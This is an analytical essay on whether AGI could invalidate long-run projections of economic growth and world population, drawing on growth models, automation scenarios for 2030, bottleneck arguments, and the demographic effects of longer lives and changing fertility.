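In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel also searched the archaeological data and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. He thought a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. A commenter replied that discarding the worst data removes only one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration, and that the better figures after 1500 do show growth speeding up continuously.

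Still, even without estimates of early populations, we know that growth must have been much slower in the distant past. If population had always grown by 1 percent a year, the 1.6 billion people of 1900 would imply a world population of about ten in the year 1. The data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, but either way, a rate that held for centuries can be badly wrong for later ones.

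### A projection made in 1750

Suppose that a demographer in 1750, just before the Industrial Revolution, had Kremer's world population figures of 610 million for 1700 and 720 million for 1750. (Nobody did, since modern censuses began only late in that century.) A cautious forecast would have extended the growth rate of the previous fifty years, 0.33 percent a year. A bolder one might have let the growth rate rise in proportion to population, as in Kremer's model.

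| Year | Constant growth (millions) | Growth proportional to population (millions) | Actual estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 850 | 878 | 900 |
| 1850 | 1,003 | 1,126 | 1,200 |
| 1900 | 1,184 | 1,569 | 1,625 |
| 1990 | 1,596 | 5,356 | 5,333 |
| 2024 | 1,786 | 61,000 | 8,200 |

The cautious projection is 6 percent too low after fifty years and 27 percent too low by 1900, which isn't a bad result for a forecast across the Industrial Revolution. It has the direction right, and it would have been a reasonable guide to how many people Asia or Europe would have to feed in 1800. A forecaster in 1750 could also have correctly predicted that China and India would still have the most people in 1900, and that most of the world would still live in the countryside.

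A forecast of output would have been much further off than the population forecast. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by Paul Christiano, estimates that the doubling of world output that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, the next took 100, and the one that ended in 1900 took 40. Someone who extended the 200-year pace from 1765 would have expected output to rise by 60 percent by 1900, but it quadrupled. Population roughly doubled over those years, so output per person nearly doubled too, whereas the old trends implied almost no change. The forecaster would have been wrong by a quarter about population and by a factor of two and a half about output.

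The bolder projection looks very accurate for 240 years, then fails completely, reaching infinity in 2027. Its success is partly luck. If the figure for 1700 is lowered from 610 to 600 million, a change well within the error of any such estimate, the projection gives 1.8 billion people in 1900 and reaches infinity in 2000. It eventually fails because births stopped rising with output. A forecaster who had correctly foreseen one regime change would still have been wrong after the next.

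### The case that AI will fit the trend

Growth sped up in the 1750 example, but later technologies did not change growth in the leading economies as visibly. According to Roodman, American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes growth in output per person at the economic frontier as constant for 150 years. Those years include electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, computers and the internet.

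In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish technologies that change daily life from those that change the nature of civilisation. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the Industrial Revolution a phase transition "in which the old parameters no longer hold". Electricity changed daily life, and removing it now would kill many people, but they argue that neither electricity nor the combustion engine on its own changed the nature of civilisation in the same way. A growth projection can therefore remain valid even when a new technology becomes indispensable.

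Some economists think the usual projections are already too optimistic. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same across countries and periods. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year from 2024, it will be 4.5 times as high by 2100, but if it rises each year by the same amount as in the first year, it will be only 2.5 times as high. However, Philippon also found that the size of the yearly increase changed from time to time in the distant past, and each of those changes is a regime change in the sense used here.

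The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it, like electricity and the internet, to have large effects spread over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which happens only as fast as people, firms and institutions change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once firms had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires caution.

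If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, *b* in the output equation stays close to 1 and *a* stays near its old value. A pension authority could then infer very little about 2060 from an impressive model released this year.

### A technology that could do the adapting

The main reply is that AI could do much of the redesigning that delayed the gains from electricity. Factories had to be redesigned by engineers, who were in limited supply. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog post whose author usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, says that AI may become the first technology more adaptable than people. When earlier machines took over a job, workers moved to one that machines couldn't do. If AI could learn the new job faster than the displaced workers, they would lose that option.

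One reader of the post objected that AI doesn't improve by adapting. When a model fails at a task, users mostly can't teach it and have to wait for the next model. If that remains true, how quickly AI can take on new tasks would depend on developers' release schedules, but it could still be much faster than retraining people.

The reply also explains why growth stopped accelerating. Through most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then birth rates fell, and more output no longer led to more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Davidson, argues that one kind of model therefore accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since about 1880. If AI replaced researchers and engineers, more output would again lead to more ideas, because an economy can turn output into more computers much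 faster than into more adults.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine objections to this account, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and a preference for human-made goods. They find none decisive and estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (above 30 percent a year) this century. They warn against confidence in their estimate of the odds because it extends growth models beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

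The reply is a strong argument against the claim that AI must resemble electricity, but a weaker one against the claim that institutions will set the pace of change. An AI can draw up the plans for a new hospital in a day, but the planning authority may still take three years to approve them. The blog post avoids this problem by describing robots that build their own industry on the asteroid Ceres, where they need no permits. That scenario assumes that robots can run an entire economy without people, and most of the dispute is about whether they can.

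### How soon anyone could tell

Growth varies from year to year, so a small regime change would be hard to detect. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Detecting a rise of D percentage points in the average would then take about (4/D)² years, using the usual rule of two standard errors. The last column of the table gives the effect of a rise that starts in 2030, assuming growth would otherwise be 3 percent.

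| Rise in annual growth | Years needed to detect it | Output in 2100 relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 1.4 times |
| 1 point | 16 | 2.0 times |
| 2 points | 4 | 3.8 times |
| 5 points | 1 | 28 times |

So the changes that would make a projection for 2100 badly wrong would be detectable soon after they began. A rise of half a point could go undetected until the 2090s, but it would make the projection only moderately wrong.

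Detecting faster growth isn't enough to show that the regime has changed, because the rise could be temporary. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, and many people announced a new economy, but the surge faded after about a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, so recovery from a crash doesn't count.

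Earlier signs should appear inside the economy. Hanson points out that a new mode of growth can exist on a small scale, growing at its own rate, long before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. World output later reached a similar pace. If an automated sector made up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, the whole economy would grow by only about 3.1 percent in the first year.

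| Years later | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 3 | 0.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 5 | 2.7 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 7 | 9.4 percent | 12.1 percent |

National accounts would show little for the first three years. Hanson also says that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the wider economy limits them. AI companies' revenue could double for several years and reflect only the successful spread of a new product. The evidence of a change of regime would be stronger if the sector kept its pace while supplying its own inputs, such as chips, power stations and repairs, without hiring in proportion to its growth.

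The most direct test is to watch b, the effect of workers on output. Over the coming decades, workforces will shrink in some countries and grow in others, and industries will automate at different times. If AI is a strong trend within the old regime, output will keep following the number of workers and their usual productivity gains, and expanding firms will still have to hire. Under a regime change, the industries that automate first would expand without more workers, and later whole countries with shrinking workforces would grow as fast as otherwise similar countries with growing ones. Comparing many industries and countries could reveal a regime change within a few years, well before world output alone would, but a gradual change could take decades to confirm.

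## Whether AGI would break the trend in economic growth

Whether output would stop following the number of workers depends on how an economy combines workers, machines and ideas. Economists usually write this down as a production function:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. If a is 0.4, then 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more workers raise it by 0.6 percent. Doubling capital raises output by only 32 percent, and a 16-fold increase triples it, because the number of workers available to run the machines stays the same.

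### Why growth is steady now

An economy builds capital by investing part of its output, so capital can't outgrow output for long. If it does, more and more of the investment goes on replacing worn-out machines, and capital slows down until it grows at the same rate as output. Putting that into the production function gives the steady rate:

growth of output = (growth of A) / (1 − a) + growth of the workforce

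Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set *a* at 0.4 for the United States and assume that, without AI, technology would improve by 1 percent a year and the workforce would grow by 0.33 percent. The formula then gives growth of 1/(1 − 0.4) + 0.33, or 2 percent a year.

Most of the projections of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined treat both of these terms as inputs, so nothing their models calculate can speed up growth.

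Other economists have tried to explain the growth of technology itself, usually with an equation like this:

dA/dt = c × R^m × A^f

The left side is the yearly addition to technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. If m is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If f is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c × R^m / A^(1−f), which stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So if research grows at a rate n, technology settles at

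growth of A = n × m / (1 − f)

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the ratio m/(1 − f) is about 0.32 for the American economy. They also found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. This means increasing research by a little over 5 percent a year. Multiplying that rate by 0.32 gives about 1.7 percent, close to the long-run growth rate of American output per person.

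On this account, economic growth has been steady because the number of researchers has risen about fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economic growth would slow if that number stopped rising, and Davidson concluded that stagnation this century is also highly plausible.

### When machines can do the workers' jobs

If machines can do everything that workers do, labour becomes another kind of capital. The economy can double its machine workers along with its ordinary machines, and output doubles as well. The 16-fold increase in capital that used to triple output now raises it 16-fold. With technology held fixed, growth settles at

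growth of output = s × B − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, B is the yearly output from a dollar of capital and d is the rate at which capital wears out. The number of people no longer appears.

This growth need not be fast. In the baseline that Korinek and colleagues use, capital is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of its value each year. That makes B, the annual output from each dollar of capital, about 0.29, and growth of 2 percent requires an investment share of about 24.5 percent. If machine workers did not change B, output would still grow by 2 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent with the same investment share would require B to be five times as high. Full automation therefore produces explosive growth only if machine workers are cheap.

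Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if people invest 20 percent of output, growth passes 30 percent a year once a machine that replaces one average American worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that such a machine would actually cost about $15,000, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and using computer prices at the time. Their central case therefore only just meets the condition. If the machine cost ten times as much, their formula would give growth of about 6 percent before wear and tear, which would cancel most of that growth. Their cost estimate covers computing and electricity but not robot bodies. On the other hand, it holds the price of hardware constant, and computers have been getting cheaper for decades. Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which they summarise, allows for that fall in price, and in it growth rises from 4.3 percent a year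 to around 40 percent once machines do most jobs.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the results of these models are highly sensitive to the exponent on capital. Output grows without limit only if doubling all the capital at least doubles output. If the exponent is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth dies away.

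This is correct, but "eventually" can be a long time. With an exponent of 0.95, an economy that starts out growing by 30 percent a year would still be growing by about 24 percent after its capital had increased a hundredfold (ignoring wear and tear). The objection rules out infinite output, which nobody expects, but has little bearing on a figure for 2100. It would matter more with an exponent of 0.7, because growth would fall to about 7.5 percent after the same increase in capital.

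### When research can be built from output

Machines could also do the research, in which case R would depend on how much output people spend on research rather than on how many people can become scientists. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and people spend the proceeds in the usual proportions. In time, capital rises by 1 percent and technology by 0.32 percent. With human workers, the extra capital adds 0.4 percent to output and the extra technology adds 0.32 percent, so the second round of gains is 0.72 percent. Later rounds shrink until the process fades out. With machine workers, the exponent on capital is 1, so the second round is 1.32 percent, later rounds are larger still, and growth keeps accelerating.

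The break-even point is an exponent of 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from this that explosive growth is hard to avoid in such models even when ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the figure of 0.32 would hold if AI researchers became abundant, and expects it to drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. It compares them to migrant workers in Qatar, whose supply is nearly unlimited, so each additional worker adds very little output. Even if the figure fell to zero, an economy run by machines would keep growing at s × B − d. Growth would no longer accelerate, but its steady rate could still be far above 2 percent.

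The acceleration is also slow on these figures, with each doubling of output raising the growth rate by only about 18 percent. An economy already on this path and growing by 3 percent a year would take around 120 years to reach 30 percent. Explosive growth before 2100 would therefore require either a jump in growth when machines take over the workers' jobs or much better returns to research than the average Bloom and colleagues found. This is compatible with Trammell and Korinek's review. Across the models they cover, fully automating production sharply raises growth, whereas automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone.

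AI research might have those better returns, because improvements in AI make the researchers themselves more productive. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors linked by two feedback loops. Progress in one sector speeds up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes output go to infinity within six years.

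The simulation does not provide a date, because its six years begin when software research is fully automated. As in Roodman's equation, the infinity is not a literal forecast. The more useful result is that the rest of the economy needed so little automation. If that holds up, growth could take off while most people still had jobs, and a forecaster who waited for machines to take over ordinary work would notice the takeoff too late.

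### Bottlenecks

In the production function above, enough capital can make up for any shortage of labour. Many real tasks don't work like that. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to operate. Such tasks are complements, like the excavator and its driver. Economists measure how well one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements. At a value of 0.5, which Korinek and colleagues use, output relative to its starting level is

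Y = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

where s₁ is the first task's share of spending at the start and x₁ is how many times more of it the economy now has.

Suppose AI makes tasks that account for 90 percent of spending nearly free, so that the economy has a thousand times as much of each, while the other tasks stay as they were. Output rises to 1/(0.9/1,000 + 0.1/1), or 9.9 times its starting level. A tenfold increase in the automated tasks would have raised it to 5.3 times. Beyond the thousandfold increase, better AI hardly raises output, because the remaining tasks account for 99 percent of spending.

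The result changes if workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which then have ten times as many workers. It also depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the maximum increase in output when 90 percent of tasks become free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | 10 times |
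| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above it, according to Korinek and colleagues, so economists can't yet say which row applies. The middle rows still allow a lot of growth. A tenfold rise over 20 years, for example, is 12 percent a year. But that gain happens only once, and afterwards the economy can grow only about as fast as people improve the tasks that machines can't do.

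Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in a study of AI and growth that if tasks are complements, spending shifts towards whatever is hard to automate, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Growth can then stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, because it depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Charles Jones puts it. Their model can also produce faster growth or even a singularity if AI automates research, although bottlenecks within research can prevent it. Whether growth accelerates in the model therefore depends on which tasks resist automation.

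Charles Jones has since become the leading advocate of this view, which he calls the theory of weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

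The historical record gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the productivity of machines at particular tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. It accounted for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. So the American economy has been automating tasks with fast-improving machines for decades, and its growth rate has barely changed.

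Their model has produced very different projections. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), which predates the late-March draft, cites figures from the paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which applies the pace of Moore's law to everything, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects at least 30 percent by then (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). The blogger found much of the talk sensible and differs from Jones mainly in expecting automation to happen earlier.

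How fast AI automates tasks therefore matters as much as whether weak links exist. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. AGI would by definition remove the cognitive bottlenecks, including choosing which matrix to invert. Physical work would remain a bottleneck until robots could do it. Work that customers or the law reserve for people would also remain.

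### Demand, and the case for a temporary boom

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that demand also limits growth. A pizzeria that gets more productive as it grows can reinvest its profits in making more pizza, but its customers will eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help produce those. Increasing returns within each firm therefore don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the whole economy. Even the rich have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. Owners could reinvest everything instead, but the think tank expects that this would create capacity nobody wants, as happened with China's ghost cities.

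These are better reasons to expect growth to slow down than to expect it never to speed up. People in rich countries consume many times what their great-grandparents did, mostly in goods and services that didn't exist then. Even if demand has a limit, an economy could grow very fast before reaching it. The point about ghost cities matters for anyone using GDP to measure living standards, because GDP counts an investment when somebody pays for it, even if it turns out to be useless.

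A harder problem is that GDP might no longer track living standards. The Foundation for American Innovation imagines people living in virtual worlds, where each could own a thousand cars for the cost of the electricity. Measured output might collapse while everyone felt richer. A projection of output could then be roughly right but useless for understanding how people live.

The think tank's own forecast is far from the 2 percent that official bodies assume. It expects science and technology to accelerate and growth to get a boost that "could be quite dramatic" as AI spreads through one industry after another, before growth slows again. But it can't imagine sustained growth of 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu had pointed out that China kept up growth of about 10 percent a year and that economies have reached about 15 percent in single years. The think tank answers that China was catching up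 from a much lower base, and that present institutions could not handle such a pace in a rich country.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues quantified many of these disagreements for the American economy in 2030. Two of them have taken different positions on growth. Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper in which output goes to infinity within six years, while Charles Jones has argued that weak links would hold growth back.

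Their model divides the economy into tasks and lets AI affect only cognitive ones, in the office, sales, professional and management jobs that employ 62 percent of American workers. To a first approximation,

gain in productivity = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × saving on each

In the middle scenario, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Output rises by more than productivity because automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. All three scenarios use the same value for labour's share but different values for the other factors, and the economists do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

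| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
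| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher, because the work that machines can't do has become scarce. Workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and nearly all the gain in output goes to the owners of capital. Long-run projections also assume a constant division of income between labour and capital, and in this scenario that assumption fails within four years.

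The result also depends on how easily the economy can add data centres and other capital. Output in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 43 percent higher if firms can get all the capital they want at an unchanged return.

The best-known low estimate was made by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2025. He also weighted the saving on each task by the task's share of the economy, and his estimate is slightly below the 1.6 percent of the modest scenario. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes it as a near-term estimate. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves a limited amount on a limited number of tasks. His estimate is a reasonable guide to what existing tools might add in a few years, but it isn't evidence against explosive growth from AGI, because AGI would change those assumptions.

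All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of American tasks and people used it for about 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The modest scenario requires that share to reach 4 percent by 2030, the substantial one 12 percent, and the extreme one 30 percent, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's growth figures can't be used to tell which is coming.

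Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. For a Nobel-level scientific discovery by AI, 39 percent expect one by then and 40 percent say it will never happen. About 30 percent think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it will cut the time by at least half.

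The economists then ran each person's answers through the model. In the median result, output in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growing by 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. In the middle half of the results, output is 3 to 19 percent higher. The economists calculated these figures from the public's views about AI; nobody in the survey forecast output. The figures also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and they may have firmer opinions about AI than the rest.

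### Why this model has no singularity

In the extreme scenario, growth of 15 percent a year comes almost entirely from machines taking over existing work, with very little from research. Apart from its usual trend, the research budget is a fixed percentage of output, so if AI raises output by 5 percent, it also raises research spending by 5 percent and productivity growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

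The model also leaves out the loop that drives the explosion in the work of Davidson and colleagues, in which research improves AI and better AI does more research. Korinek and colleagues fix the path of AI's abilities in advance for each scenario, so any self-improvement is already part of the assumptions. In their model, physical tasks also hold research back, and robots don't improve. The economists say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably too low, and they stop at 2030 largely because of robots. The absence of a singularity in this model isn't evidence against one, because Korinek and colleagues excluded it when they built the model.

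The equations still give a useful limit on how much AI could raise output without robots. Suppose that AI did all cognitive work at no cost, which is roughly AGI without a body, and that the displaced workers had moved to the remaining jobs. In the model, output would then be about seven times its level without AI if capital were freely available, and a little under six times under the paper's own assumption about capital. Larger gains would require machines that do physical work, or faster technological progress than the model allows.

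### What a fast decade does to a figure for 2100

Even a brief boom can make a projection to 2100 wrong. If output grows by 2 percent a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, it increases by a factor of about 4.3 (1.02^74). If it grows by 15 percent a year for the first ten years and 2 percent a year for the other 64, it increases by a factor of about 14 (4.05 × 3.55). With 30 percent growth in those first ten years, the factor is about 49 (13.8 × 3.55).

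| Path of output after 2026 | Output in 2100 (2026 = 1) | Year in which output reaches 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year throughout | 4.3 | 2100 |
| 8.3 percent above that path from 2030 | 4.7 | 2096 |
| 32.4 percent above that path from 2030 | 5.7 | 2086 |
| 15 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 14 | 2040 |
| 30 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 49 | 2032 |

If AI raises output by 2030 and growth then returns to normal, the projection remains reasonably accurate even in the extreme scenario. Output in 2100 would be 5.7 times today's level, well within the range of 2.1 to 8.9 that results from varying ordinary growth between 1 and 3 percent. A full decade of 15 percent growth would push output in 2100 above that range, and the economy would reach the size projected for 2100 around 2040.

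The temporary boom that the Foundation for American Innovation expects could therefore make a projection for 2100 badly wrong, largely regardless of whether 30 percent growth could last. A further ten years of 15 percent growth after the extreme scenario would bring American output to about 4.4 times its level without AI, within the limit for AI without robots. Ten years at 30 percent would bring it to about 15 times, more than twice that limit. These multiples are for the United States alone, and world output would match them only if the boom spread everywhere at about the same time.

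Forecasters' stated ranges come closer to covering a boom than their central figures suggest. Davidson reports a survey in which experts expected output per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2100 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. After allowing for the UN's projected population, a decade of 15 percent growth would bring the average for the whole period to about 3.4 percent a year, little more than one standard deviation above the mean. A decade of 30 percent growth would bring it to about 5.1 percent, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth would stay below 5 percent. But the experts probably weren't thinking of AI, because the organisers had shown them growth figures for 1900 to 2000 without mentioning the longer record or anything that might speed growth up. The experts also rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

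Ten years of 15 percent growth multiply output by the same amount in the 2030s as in the 2080s, so the date of the boom does not affect the output figure for 2100, provided the boom is over by then. Someone who expects AGI in the 2070s has as much reason to distrust that figure as someone who expects it in 2030, but can still use the figure for 2060. The date matters a great deal, however, for a population such as Japan's.

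## Whether AGI would change how many people there are

AGI could change the number of people only by changing births, deaths or migration, and each of these takes a different amount of time to affect the total. No technology could quadruple the number of 40-year-olds in ten years, although very fast growth could quadruple an economy in that time, starting at almost any date.

### Who is already alive

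Everyone who will be 24 or older at the end of 2050 was born by the end of 2026. AGI could change how many of them survive and where they live, but later changes in birth rates can't affect their number. *World death and birth rate* (StatisticsTimes, 2026) lists yearly UN figures that include 3.2 billion births from 2027 to 2050 and imply a population of about 9.7 billion in 2050, so about two thirds of those people are already alive.

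Therefore, only deaths or migration can change the number of workers over 24 or women aged 25 to 49 in 2050. The same is true of the number of pensioners until 2092, since everyone who will turn 65 before then is already alive. The UN's projection of 2.2 billion people aged 65 and over in the late 2070s doesn't depend on future births, but the number of workers supporting them does, because most of those workers haven't been born yet. Schools are the most exposed to changes in birth rates, since every primary school pupil of 2040 has yet to be born.

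Population momentum also limits the effect a baby boom could have. The UN Population Division projects that in countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women aged 15 to 49 will shrink by a third between 2024 and 2054, so any rise in births per woman would apply to fewer women each year. In 18 countries, the population would probably keep falling even after a substantial rebound in fertility, because so many people there are old.

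Some of the UN's probabilities are less reliable than its population totals. In 24 countries with shrinking populations and fewer than 1.4 births per woman, it puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1 percent. That estimate is based on a historical record without AGI. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in time, and a 2 percent chance of restoring fertility to 2.1 if it does, the probability is about 1 percent, ten times the UN's figure.

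### What longer lives would add

The UN projects that annual deaths will rise from 64 million in 2026 to 92 million in 2050 and 123 million in 2100, mainly because the population is ageing. It projects 5.6 billion deaths in total from 2050 to 2099. If AI-driven medicine halved the death rate at every age from 2050, the population in 2100 would exceed the UN's projection by far less than half that total, or 2.8 billion, because someone who survives a heart attack at 80 will usually die of something else within a decade or two.

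A better estimate uses Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 observation that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. They now double with about every eight years of age. Halving them gives an 80-year-old the risk that a 72-year-old had before, which delays death by about eight years on average. The extra people alive in 2100 are then roughly the 970 million whom the UN expects to die in the preceding eight years.

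| Death rates from 2050 | Average delay in death | Extra people in 2100 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the UN projects | – | – | 10.2 billion |
| Halved | 8 years | 1.0 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Cut to a quarter | 16 years | 1.9 billion | 12.1 billion |
| Cut to a tenth | 27 years | 3.2 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Nobody dies | – | 5.6 billion | 15.8 billion |

The date of the breakthrough hardly affects the population in 2100, as long as it comes a few decades before then, but it matters more for the population in 2050. If death rates halved in 2035, at most 0.6 billion more people would be alive in 2050, nearly all of them old.

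Global life expectancy rose by about eight years in the three decades to 2024, so another eight-year gain is not far-fetched. But much of the past gain came from preventing child deaths, and once few children die, preventing more of those deaths adds little. The UN expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or over, compared with 17 percent in 1995.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and thinks lifespans could double to about 150. Part of his argument is that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. That comparison is weak, because the first doubling came largely from preventing early deaths. Demographers usually estimate that eliminating all cancer would add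 only about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, since the people spared would soon face heart disease or dementia.

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Amodei expects AI to help medicine do that, so the disagreement is more about what AI can do in a laboratory than about demography. Sceptics also have a poor forecasting record. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly exceeding supposed limits.

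Even a drug that lengthens human life would take time to prove effective, because a trial has to wait for its participants to age unless regulators accept a blood test as a substitute. New science matters less for the nearly 5 million children under five who die each year, because vaccines and skilled birth attendants could already save many of them.

### Births matter more in the long run

A change in births per woman has a small effect on population at first and then compounds, because it also changes the number of future parents. The table shows what happens if births per woman change permanently in 2035. It assumes a generation of 29 years and ignores the few deaths before 2100 among those born after 2035.

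| Births per woman from 2035 | World population in 2050 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 8.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 20 percent lower | 9.2 billion | 7.8 billion |
| As the UN projects | 9.7 billion | 10.2 billion |
| 20 percent higher | 10.1 billion | 13.1 billion |
| 50 percent higher | 10.7 billion | 18.4 billion |

A 20 percent change in fertility would alter the projected population for 2100 more than halving every death rate would, but researchers can't say whether AGI would raise or lower fertility.

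One argument that AGI would increase births is that it would make children easier to raise. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, blames falling fertility on modernity, which makes it easier to remain childless and harder to have a third child. Free tutors, shorter working hours and robots that cook and clean would reduce the money and time needed to raise that third child.

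Some evidence suggests that free time affects how many children people have. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, surveyed workers in 38 countries and found that couples in which both partners work from home at least one day a week have 0.32 more children than couples in which neither does. This may be because people who want children choose such jobs. But the economists also found that American births rose faster where job advertisements shifted towards home working. If that link is causal, home working added 68,000 American births in 2024, or nearly 2 percent. AGI could free far more time than home working does, but people who work from home keep their salaries, and people whose jobs AGI replaces might not.

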